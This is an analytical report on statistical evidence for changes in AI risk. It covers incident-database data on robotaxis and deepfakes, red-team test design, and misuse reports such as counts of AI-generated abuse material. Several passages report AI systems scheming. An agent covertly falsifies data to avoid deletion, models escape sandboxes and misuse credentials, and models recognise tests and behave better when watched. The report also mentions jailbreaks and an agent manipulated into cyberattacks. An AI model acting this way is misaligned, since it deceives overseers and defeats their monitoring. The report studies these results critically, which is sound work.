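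The method has four inputs: incidents from the AI Incident Database, a measure of exposure, the usual reporting delays, and Google searches as a measure of public attention. The researchers use nowcasting to estimate recent incidents that haven't been reported yet, divide the counts by exposure where they can, and adjust for attention. They then look for breaks in the data and assign each month or period a phase based on its recent trend and how many standard deviations its level is from the average.

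Those two numbers can't reveal whether anyone has mitigated anything. Under the rules, "endemic and mitigated" just means a middling level that isn't rising.

### Self-driving cars

Researchers can check the method in California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts since 2019 with California's collision reports.

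The two series were barely correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow news coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which still wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

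This test was somewhat biased against the database, because its 75 incidents include crashes of Teslas with driver-assistance software and a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires, none of which would appear in California's reports on test vehicles. Small numbers also limit the correlation. If California had nine collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and the database contained a random sample of one in twelve of them, the correlation would be only about 0.45.

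Kappa has a similar problem. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months compared, so the rules gave those months the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California had collisions every month and never got that phase, so the two could not have agreed in those 46 months whatever the quality of the data. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, when chance would produce about eight. (Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as 85 months, but their dates span only 74.)

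A changepoint search found three breaks in the database and five in the California reports. Two of the breaks, in February 2021 and November 2024, appear in both. All the break dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month. That leaves about 14 possible dates. If three breaks in one series and five in the other were placed at random among those dates, the two series would share at least two breaks more than a quarter of the time. The two shared breaks are therefore little evidence that the database detects real changes.

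The best evidence against relying on news reports is a single case, in which Cruise suspended its operations after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise's reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. Over the next six months, vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose instead, because journalists were writing about Cruise. The rise wasn't statistically significant.

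Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, they counted 39 incidents against 23.4 million miles driven in California, or 1.67 per million miles, and the monthly rate drifted downwards. They infer that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than more danger. But the downward trend could easily be chance (p = 0.274), and the incident count includes some from outside California, while the mileage does not.

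Monthly counts are so low that whether a harm is classed as under control depends on whether a month with a single incident counts as high. The study puts 13 of its 128 months, or 10%, in the "endemic and unmitigated" phase and concludes that vehicle incidents have never settled at a high level. Its stated cut-off for a high level is 0.3 standard deviations above average, and a month with one incident is about 0.44 above. Applying that cut-off would move another 26 months into the "unmitigated" phase and bring it to 30%. The published 10% matches a cut-off of 0.5.

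The researchers also gave their hidden Markov model six states only because there were six phases. To their credit, they report most of these problems themselves, and their main conclusion is that no such model should determine phases on its own.

### Deepfakes

Nobody has to report deepfakes, so there was nothing to check the second case against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They found a break in March 2022, followed by 43 months at a higher level, and described the change as irreversible.

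The study links the March 2022 break to "the mainstream release of high-fidelity generative tools", and names Roop and FaceFusion, two free programs that swap one face for another in a video. But the programs' GitHub pages were not created until 2023, Roop's on 28 May and FaceFusion's on 17 August, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms (*Roop*; *FaceFusion*). An appendix to the study also describes Roop as the tool behind a "2023 viral explosion". So these programs can't have caused the break, and the study offers no other cause for its date.

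The date itself is also doubtful. When the researchers lowered the penalty for extra breaks, they got five periods instead of three:

| Period | Incidents a month | Adjusted level (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
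| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

In this version, the level for most of 2022 was the same as before the pandemic. The jump came in January 2023 and had disappeared by February 2025. Only 25 of the 43 months were clearly high. Another check varied how quickly old software loses weight. With the main analysis's setting, the main break in that check moved to September 2021.

In the last row, the six-phase rules classify the period as "rare and mitigated", although deepfake incidents were more frequent than ever, at 13.2 a month. This odd result comes from the measure of exposure, the total GitHub stars of eight deepfake programs. That total was still growing quickly, so the incidents looked few by comparison.

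The researchers chose the eight programs from a list of the most popular in December 2025, which excludes older programs that people have abandoned and every commercial service. They also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so the highest exposure is always ten times the lowest, regardless of how much use grew. Recorded incidents rose 66-fold between the first and last rows of the table. Incidents per unit of exposure therefore rose almost sevenfold if exposure grew tenfold, but fell by a third if it grew a hundredfold. We don't know which is closer to the truth, so the study can't show whether deepfake software became more dangerous per use.

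Another problem is that the researchers first fitted a smooth curve that already allowed incidents to accelerate over time, then looked for breaks in the gaps between the curve and the data. A break there may only mean that the curve has the wrong shape. They also set the model's overdispersion at 1.5, although 0.5 fitted better, because the better fit left too little variation for the changepoint search. They report that the rise also appears with other settings, and recorded deepfake incidents clearly went up and stayed up. Most of the uncertainty is about when the change happened and why.

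The study's policy advice has weaker support. It concludes that rules on individual platforms can reduce deepfake harm while international declarations can't, based mainly on a fall in the adjusted level after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 (p = 0.002). This result compares the three months before the change with the three months after. At the rates in the table, each period would contain about one incident across all platforms.

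### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues propose a panel of experts who would read the incident reports, look at the statistics and declare a phase, much as health officials declare an epidemic. They worked through the self-driving car incidents themselves, without the California data, to show what a panel might conclude, but they didn't convene one.

They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. These are sensible readings of the reports, but the researchers already knew the industry's history and had seen the California data. The last two dates also don't match any break in the collision reports. The nearest breaks were in December 2021 and August 2023.

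More importantly, they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents come from changes in mileage. That may be true of self-driving cars, but an expert panel that starts from this assumption rules out a higher harm rate before looking at the evidence, and can detect little besides growth in exposure.

Experts would probably help. A specialist, for example, would have noticed that Roop came out in 2023. To find out how much they help, someone could give several expert panels the same incident reports and have each assign phases independently before seeing the mandatory collision data. If the panels disagreed, or did no better than the software's kappa of 0.062, there would be little reason to trust their declarations about deepfakes, where no such check exists.

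### Where the analogy with disease fails

Large outbreaks of an infectious disease usually begin as small ones, so agencies that catch the first few cases can act before there are thousands. Many AI failures don't spread this way. If a company releases a faulty update to 100 million people, they are all exposed that day, and there may be no early cluster to find. The harm can also stop in an afternoon if the company withdraws the update. Misuse is more like an infection because criminals copy methods that work, but they also change their methods when they learn how investigators detect them.

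The word "endemic" can also be misleading when applied to AI incident data. A disease can settle at a steady level because infection and immunity balance each other, but a steady number of entries in the AI Incident Database might mean only that its editors have no time to add more.

Doctors can usually confirm a case with a test, but no test can confirm that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. The closest substitute is the record of the conversation, which often belongs to the company under suspicion. The doctors in Recife could not infect pregnant women with Zika to see what happened, but AI investigators who can get the records and the model can run a comparable experiment. They can give the exact model that produced the harmful reply the same conversation a thousand times and count how often it does so again.

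## What red-team findings can show

In most automated red-team tests, testers know the number of trials, as they would if they ran one conversation a thousand times. They can also hold the conditions fixed and repeat the test on the next model.

Red-team tests can reveal a change much sooner than incident records can. Telling two severe incidents a year from one takes 36 years of records, with 18 incidents expected in the half before the change and 36 in the half after. Red-team tests reach the same expected counts with about 1,800 runs of each model, if the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%. A company can finish these runs before it releases the new model, so nobody has to be harmed first.

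### Sampling and searching

That calculation assumes that testers *sample*, meaning they draw test cases by a fixed rule and count every result. Many red-teamers *search* instead. They try an attack, see how close it came, adjust it, and stop when something works.

Suppose a tester spends two weeks finding a prompt that makes a chatbot give forbidden instructions every time. This proves that the failure is possible, but perhaps no user would ever type that prompt, or perhaps thousands will after someone posts it on a forum. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find behaviours too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

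Searches are more useful as evidence about mechanisms, because one success can reveal an ability that earlier models lacked.

A determined search nearly always finds some failure, so finding one is a poor measure of change. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release, every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The release says safeguards were nevertheless improving, citing the time AISI's red-teamers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Search time can show a change that a yes-or-no result would miss, but it also depends on the red-teamers, and it will fall if they get better tools even when the safeguards stay the same.

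### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose that testers sample 10,000 cases and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, or about e^(−10,000*p*). It drops to 5% when 10,000*p* is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Higher rates would make a clean result even less likely, which gives the *rule of three*:

**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure**

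If a model has no failures in 10,000 trials, its failure rate could still be up to about 3 in 10,000, at a 95% confidence limit. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean up to about 30,000 failures a day.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 trials reveal at least one failure | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
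| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 100 |

To be equally confident of less than one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure.

*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit looks for misbehaviour in roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios. If a behaviour never appeared in 2,000 independent runs, its rate could still be as high as 0.15%. That limit applies only to situations like those in the audit, so multiplying it by the number of daily users would wrongly treat the simulated scenarios as a sample of ordinary use.

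The rule also requires independent trials. If the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts run 100 times each, the model might still fail on about three in every 100 new prompts.

A few failures after a clean run may not mean much either. Suppose the old model had no failures in 10,000 trials and the new one had three in another 10,000. If the two models are equally safe, the chance that all three failures would come from the new one is one in eight. With five failures, the chance falls to one in 32.

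### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to get more information from a small test. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question, rather than recording only whether the model failed. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and a test that ran it once would probably record a pass.

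The most dangerous queries account for much of the risk. The researchers therefore take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, fit a curve to them, and extend it to the number of queries expected after release:

**−ln(highest elicitation probability) ≈ C ÷ nᵏ**

Here *n* is the number of queries, and *C* and *k* are fitted parameters. The curve's shape comes from extreme value theory, assuming the probabilities, after a transformation, have an exponential tail.

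In the following made-up example, each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in "1 in 100,000,000":

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly record no failures, yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that works about a third of the time. (Testers don't need 100 million runs to measure the first value, because software can calculate a model's probability of producing a particular sentence directly.)

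Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

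When the test had contained no highly effective queries, the method's estimate of how common they would be was typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's estimate was off by a factor of thousands.

The researchers also tested whether different standing instructions led a model to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instruction in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act.

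Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to 100 million daily uses would have to cover 100,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but attackers change their methods when an attack fails.

Those assumptions make the forecast a useful baseline for detecting a new regime, because it predicts how failures will grow if only the number of queries changes. If a company sees many more failures than forecast, either the forecast was poor or something else has changed. Comparing the curves of two models could also reveal a difference before either has failed.

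### How test design changes the rate

A failure rate belongs to a model in a particular set-up, and small changes to the set-up can alter it enormously. In one experiment, an AI agent working on a budget learned that deleting the agent itself was the cheapest option. The researchers counted how often it schemed by covertly falsifying the data. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 runs of each version:

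| Set-up | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 3% |
| With instructions from earlier safety tests that encouraged pursuit of goals | 91% |
| With an instruction from a commercial AI browser | 59% |
| Browser instruction, file-editing tool removed | 7% |
| Browser instruction, all tools removed | 63% |
| Browser instruction, no threat of deletion | 3% |

Chance can't explain a drop from 59% to 7% in samples this large. But few people would have predicted that removing one tool would nearly eliminate scheming while removing all of them would not. In some versions, telling the agent that the user would check the spreadsheet later made scheming more common, apparently because it drew the agent's attention to the opportunity to edit the file first. If a company had removed the file-editing tool between testing two models, it could have reported a large improvement in safety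 that came entirely from the change to the test.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), with something useful outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple changes to the set-up cut this by up to 96%. Reaching outside is much more common than misusing what is there. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the latest models misused the files or login details they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests, compared with 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

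None of these percentages measures how often models misbehave in ordinary work, because they come from tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's own use of the model detected it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure covers somewhat different behaviour and excludes anything the monitors missed, but it is a better guide to frequency than those tests.

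### When testers try harder

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, ten attacks will produce at least one success about 10% of the time, and 500 attacks will do so about 99% of the time. So if testers broke the new model but not the old one, the reason may be only that they attacked the new model 500 times and the old one ten times.

Effort also affects what searches of old test records find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's look-back search found three incidents but missed a fourth, which the company found a few weeks later in records outside that search.

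Testers also improve their tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores of any model to date, and says the company has broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These additions make the tests more realistic, but they can also make new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the old scenarios and 9% of the new ones. If half the scenarios in the next audit are new, the overall rate will rise from 1% to 5% even if the model hasn't changed. Running the older models on the new scenarios, or reporting results for the old scenarios separately, would allow a fair comparison.

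### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose an old model and a new one would each misbehave in 10% of the tests they don't recognise and in none of the tests they do. If the old model recognises 20% of tests and the new one 80%, their measured rates will be 8% and 2%, and the new model will look four times safer.

Researchers often look for signs of test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the budget experiment, such remarks appeared in at most 2% of Gemini 3 Pro's runs. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the experiment's researchers treated the scheming rates they measured as lower bounds. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's assessment underestimated that model's awareness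 of being tested. The critique adds that the AI systems used as evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. The company also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

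Comparing test results with monitored real use can partly check whether the results hold outside testing. If the failure rate in tests falls fourfold between two models but the rate in similar real tasks stays level, the new model may only be better at recognising tests.

### Trends across model generations

Testing a series of models gives better evidence than a single comparison. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% on average by late 2025. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, this measure will stop showing progress once models can do nearly every task. AISI also tracks task lengths, which have no fixed ceiling. The faster doubling it estimated in February 2026 implies that they grow about 5.9-fold a year, up from 2.8-fold. But these are trends in ability, and a model may be able to do something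 harmful that it rarely does.

Measures of behaviour rise and fall more unevenly. On Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so whether it was a setback depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 had the best overall score. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in tests of agents without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products. In longer conversations, it had improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. With this many measures, an analyst can nearly always find one that has got worse.

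A measure that moves steadily may give little warning of a sudden change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses an exercise in which people used Anthropic's models on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz considers this a modest improvement but doubts that the method would detect a step change in advance. Anthropic likewise warns in its risk report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

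### When a change between models is a new regime

A change in a test result is strong evidence of a new risk regime only if it meets four conditions:

1. Testers gave both models the same cases, tools, instructions and number of attempts, and graded them in the same way.
2. The gap is too large for chance to explain, and it remains when testers make small changes to the set-up.
3. The change persists in later models and with the safeguards that users actually get.
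4. Real use shows a matching change in harm, or there is good reason to expect one.

A newly discovered mechanism needs less statistical evidence, but testers still have to put the same effort into testing older models, or they may mistake an old ability for a new one.

Misuse fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to at most 1.6% for the latest Claude models, which meets some of these conditions. If each model faced all of the roughly 1,700 scenarios, that is about 440 cases against 27 or fewer, too large a difference to plausibly be chance. Several models share the improvement, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one release. If it also holds in real use, it would be a new regime with lower risk.

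Confirming that would take far more data than the test did, because misbehaviour in ordinary work is rare. If the rate started at one in 10,000 responses, detecting a drop by half would require about 360,000 monitored responses from each model.

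## What misuse reports can show

Red-team tests imitate attackers, while misuse reports describe real ones. The number of cases a company publishes depends on four things:

**published cases = cases on the service × share detected × share of those investigated × share of those published**

Suppose 1,000 groups misuse a chatbot in a year, and the company detects 300 of them, investigates 30 and publishes reports on six. If it reports on nine the next year, the rise could come from a change in the number of groups misusing the chatbot or in the share that the company detects, investigates or publishes.

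OpenAI's recent threat reports are case studies. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers one network of accounts, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers two. This difference doesn't mean that propaganda doubled in the six weeks between the reports.

In the October report, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America as Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what their fake research centre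 published was produced by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The rating applies to the whole operation, so it is weak evidence that AI has made propaganda more dangerous.

### Bans, removals and policy changes

Companies also publish totals of banned accounts and removed content. These totals can rise because abuse has grown, detection has improved, or the company has changed its rules.

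*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports an extreme example of how a policy change can affect the counts. More than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024 were removals of "discoverable links" to ChatGPT conversations, which it deleted in bulk when it dropped that feature. If an analyst included those removals, even a fivefold rise in all other actions by 2025 would look like no change.

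Few of these totals form a consistent series. OpenAI's figures for notices and moderation under EU law begin in 2024, though its figures for material reported to NCMEC, the US child-protection hotline, go back to 2023. Anthropic's figures for banned accounts do not cover 2023 and have a gap in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic also gave Verizon, which publishes an annual study of data breaches, information on 793 "threat actors" who broke its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. That count covers a clear period, but there is no earlier year to compare it with.

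Google's threat reports, as Mengesha and colleagues summarise them, describe new techniques as Google's analysts see them. In 2025 these included the first malware with a language model built in and an underground market for AI attack tools. Such reports can show when a mechanism appeared, but not how common it has become.

### Combining biased series

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* averages several series to try to offset the flaws in each. Its incident index combines AI Incident Database entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. Each series is meant to start at 1 in 2023.

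By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents had roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by 80%. The analysts recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. In the exception, which used only company disclosures to measure incidents, the incident index rose 146-fold. The analysts attribute that rise to missing data for 2023.

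The 44 results are less reassuring than they seem, because most of them share most of their data. Leaving out one series also doesn't remove a bias that the remaining series share. To keep pace with usage, the AI Incident Database would have needed about 19 times as many entries in 2025 as in 2023, which its few editors could hardly have written. The ratio of entries to usage would therefore have fallen even if AI had become no safer. The analysts themselves suspect that growing underreporting is the database's main bias.

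The published average without the AI Incident Database is also odd. It is 5.9, but removing one of four series can raise a simple average of 3.8 to about 5.0 at most. The gaps in the 2023 data have probably affected more than the one exception.

The fairest comparison uses a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by only about 12%. The real improvement could be larger if detection got better, but a 12% fall is much weaker evidence of progress than the 80% fall.

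### An explosion of reports to NCMEC

According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the hotline received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, more than 22 times the 2024 total.

Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It had been scanning its AI training data for matches with known abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for many different reasons. In July 2025 The New York Times described the 485,000 reports from the first half of the year as an explosion of AI-produced material. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images.

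Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse images. Amazon told reporters that it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's later breakdown makes that look too confident. Its categories for reports from everyone except Amazon add up to about 330,000, almost five times the 2024 total of about 67,000. If that total included all of the roughly 31,000 reports Amazon's AI division sent in 2024, reports from everyone else rose about ninefold.

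Part of that rise may still come from reporting. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, roughly 80 times as many as a year earlier, according to Wired figures cited by MediaPost. ChatGPT messages grew about 5.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, so reports per message rose perhaps 14-fold. This could be because users became more abusive or because OpenAI got better at detecting abuse.

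NCMEC's breakdown of its 2025 reports doesn't settle whether they reflect a new risk regime or an extreme event. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Another 133,000 don't explain how AI was involved. NCMEC has broken down only the 2025 total, so nobody can compare the categories with 2024. Reporting rules can also change the counts. The same document says that reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025, after a new law required platforms to send them.

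### A steadier count from the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts abuse material that its staff have examined. Seventeen analysts search for it and follow up reports from the public, according to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. They assess the material using a test from UK law. Software filters out identical copies, but a copy with one altered pixel counts as new. The main count includes AI-generated images that could pass for photographs.

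| | AI-generated videos | AI-generated still images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | About 7,000 | About 7,000 |
| 2025 | 3,443 | 4,586 | 8,029 |

The number of videos rose more than 260-fold, while the number of still images fell by about a third. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total rose 14%, so an analyst who tracked only the total would have missed the shift toward video.

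The number of videos also rose abruptly. The IWF found two in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, according to The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025). Subtracting these counts from the annual totals gives 11 in the second half of 2024 and 2,157 in the second half of 2025.

Videos are often found in batches, so the 3,443 videos are not independent events. But even batches of 500 would mean about seven finds in 2025 and almost none in 2024. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, the chance of a split that uneven would be less than 2%.

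IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that its count of AI-generated videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. If these factors explained the whole rise, analysts would have to have found a share of the existing videos 260 times larger in 2025 than in 2024. That is hard to believe, because the same team had already found about 7,000 AI-generated still images in 2024.

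The release in 2025 of several video-generating models that anyone can download is also a plausible mechanism, since the IWF's analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. The AI-generated videos were more severe too, with 65% in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

The IWF's video count is therefore much better evidence of a new risk regime than NCMEC's total, even though that total is hundreds of times larger. The video count doesn't measure how many people make such videos or how many children they harm. Offenders also didn't abandon still images for good. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. As AI images improve, analysts may mistake more of them for photographs and leave them out of the AI count.

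### What a first case proves

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with minimal human intervention. The title of Anthropic's report uses the more careful phrase "first reported".

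One genuine case is enough to prove that something is possible. If Anthropic's account is accurate, attackers could get a 2025 model to do most of the work of a large hacking campaign. The case doesn't show that earlier models would have failed at the same task.

A single detected campaign is also almost no guide to how often such campaigns occur. If Anthropic detects one in ten, then on average nine would go unnoticed before the first one it catches. One detection in a year would be compatible with an expected number of campaigns anywhere from less than one to about 56 a year, not counting those that used other companies' models.

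Mengesha and colleagues cite outside assessments by Verizon, IBM's security researchers and FS-ISAC, a financial-industry group, which all concluded that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster, cheaper or easier. None of the three disputes that the November campaign happened. A lasting rise in familiar attacks would still be a new risk regime.

Later evidence makes it less likely that the November case was a freak event. Mengesha and colleagues report that malware written with AI help was common by 2026. The typical threat actor among the 793 in Anthropic's data asked Claude for help with about 15 hacking techniques, and a few asked about 40 or 50. But asking Claude for help is different from having it run the attack, so the 793 can't be treated as repeats of the November case.

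### Attackers who respond to being counted

Most of the statistics in earlier sections assume that counting harmful events doesn't affect the events themselves. That holds for faulty robotaxis, but fraudsters may change their behaviour when a regulator starts keeping records.

Attackers disguise themselves. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the operators of the Latin American campaign used VPNs to hide their location. Banned users can also open new accounts, so a company that bans one group ten times may report ten bans.

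People who misuse AI copy each other. If 20 groups adopt a fraud that worked for another group, 21 groups are now committing it, but they are all using the same new method. The harm has grown, but an analyst who treats the 21 as independent discoveries will overstate the evidence that AI has made fraud easier to invent.

The most serious problem is that attackers can move to models nobody monitors. Suppose 100 groups use a company's chatbot for fraud and the company catches 60. A year later there are 200 groups, but 150 run downloaded models on their own computers. The company catches 30 of the remaining 50. Its bans have halved even though the number of groups has doubled and its detection rate is still 60%. The offenders the IWF watches already favour downloadable models, and many of the attacks behind the British cyber agency's "marked rise" used them too.

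### Why two kinds of misuse were unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues had trouble separating harm from exposure for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. The right measure of exposure is the number of attempts, including failures, but victims rarely report failed attacks.

For cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues looked at data breaches in financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. Verizon recorded 117 in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the breaches across the sector involved firms of unknown size, and the organisations that supply Verizon's data change every year, so the fall among large firms could easily be noise. Verizon also doesn't record which breaches involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether harm rose or fell, or how much attempts grew.

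The direction was clearer for deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. But the FBI only began reporting separately on AI in 2025, when about 4,400 of these complaints mentioned it. Victims may not know that a video was fake, and older surveys suggest that only about 5% of people defrauded in mass-market scams complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau.

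Security companies' figures suggest that attempted deepfake scams are growing even faster than losses, and Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that the scams have become less harmful per attempt. They still declined to classify the scams, which seems right because the figures cover everything from face-swap attacks to calls to contact centres. Banks that block suspicious payments see some of the failed scams, and consistent records of those would be a better starting point than the security companies' figures.

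## Did AI agents enter a new risk regime in 2026?

Misuse reports cover people who use AI to harm others. In 2026, AI agents that did harm nobody had asked them to do caused more alarm. In July, hundreds of agents took part in breaking into a real company. The evidence on whether this was a new risk regime is a rising count of incidents on social media, the July breach, and the searches of old test records that followed it.

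### A fivefold rise on social media

The rising count comes from *Scheming in the wild*. Its researchers collected posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and filtered them in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI along with scheming or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possible reports | 183,420 |
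| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The definition is broad. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can count, even if it hides nothing.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, flagged posts rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

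These comparisons count against the simplest explanation, that X users were just posting more about AI misbehaving. If that were the cause, flagged posts and incidents should have risen at about the same pace. Claude Opus 4.6 scored every flagged post by the same rules, so a change of editors or definitions can't explain the rise. On a trial set of 52 posts, its scores agreed with two human reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

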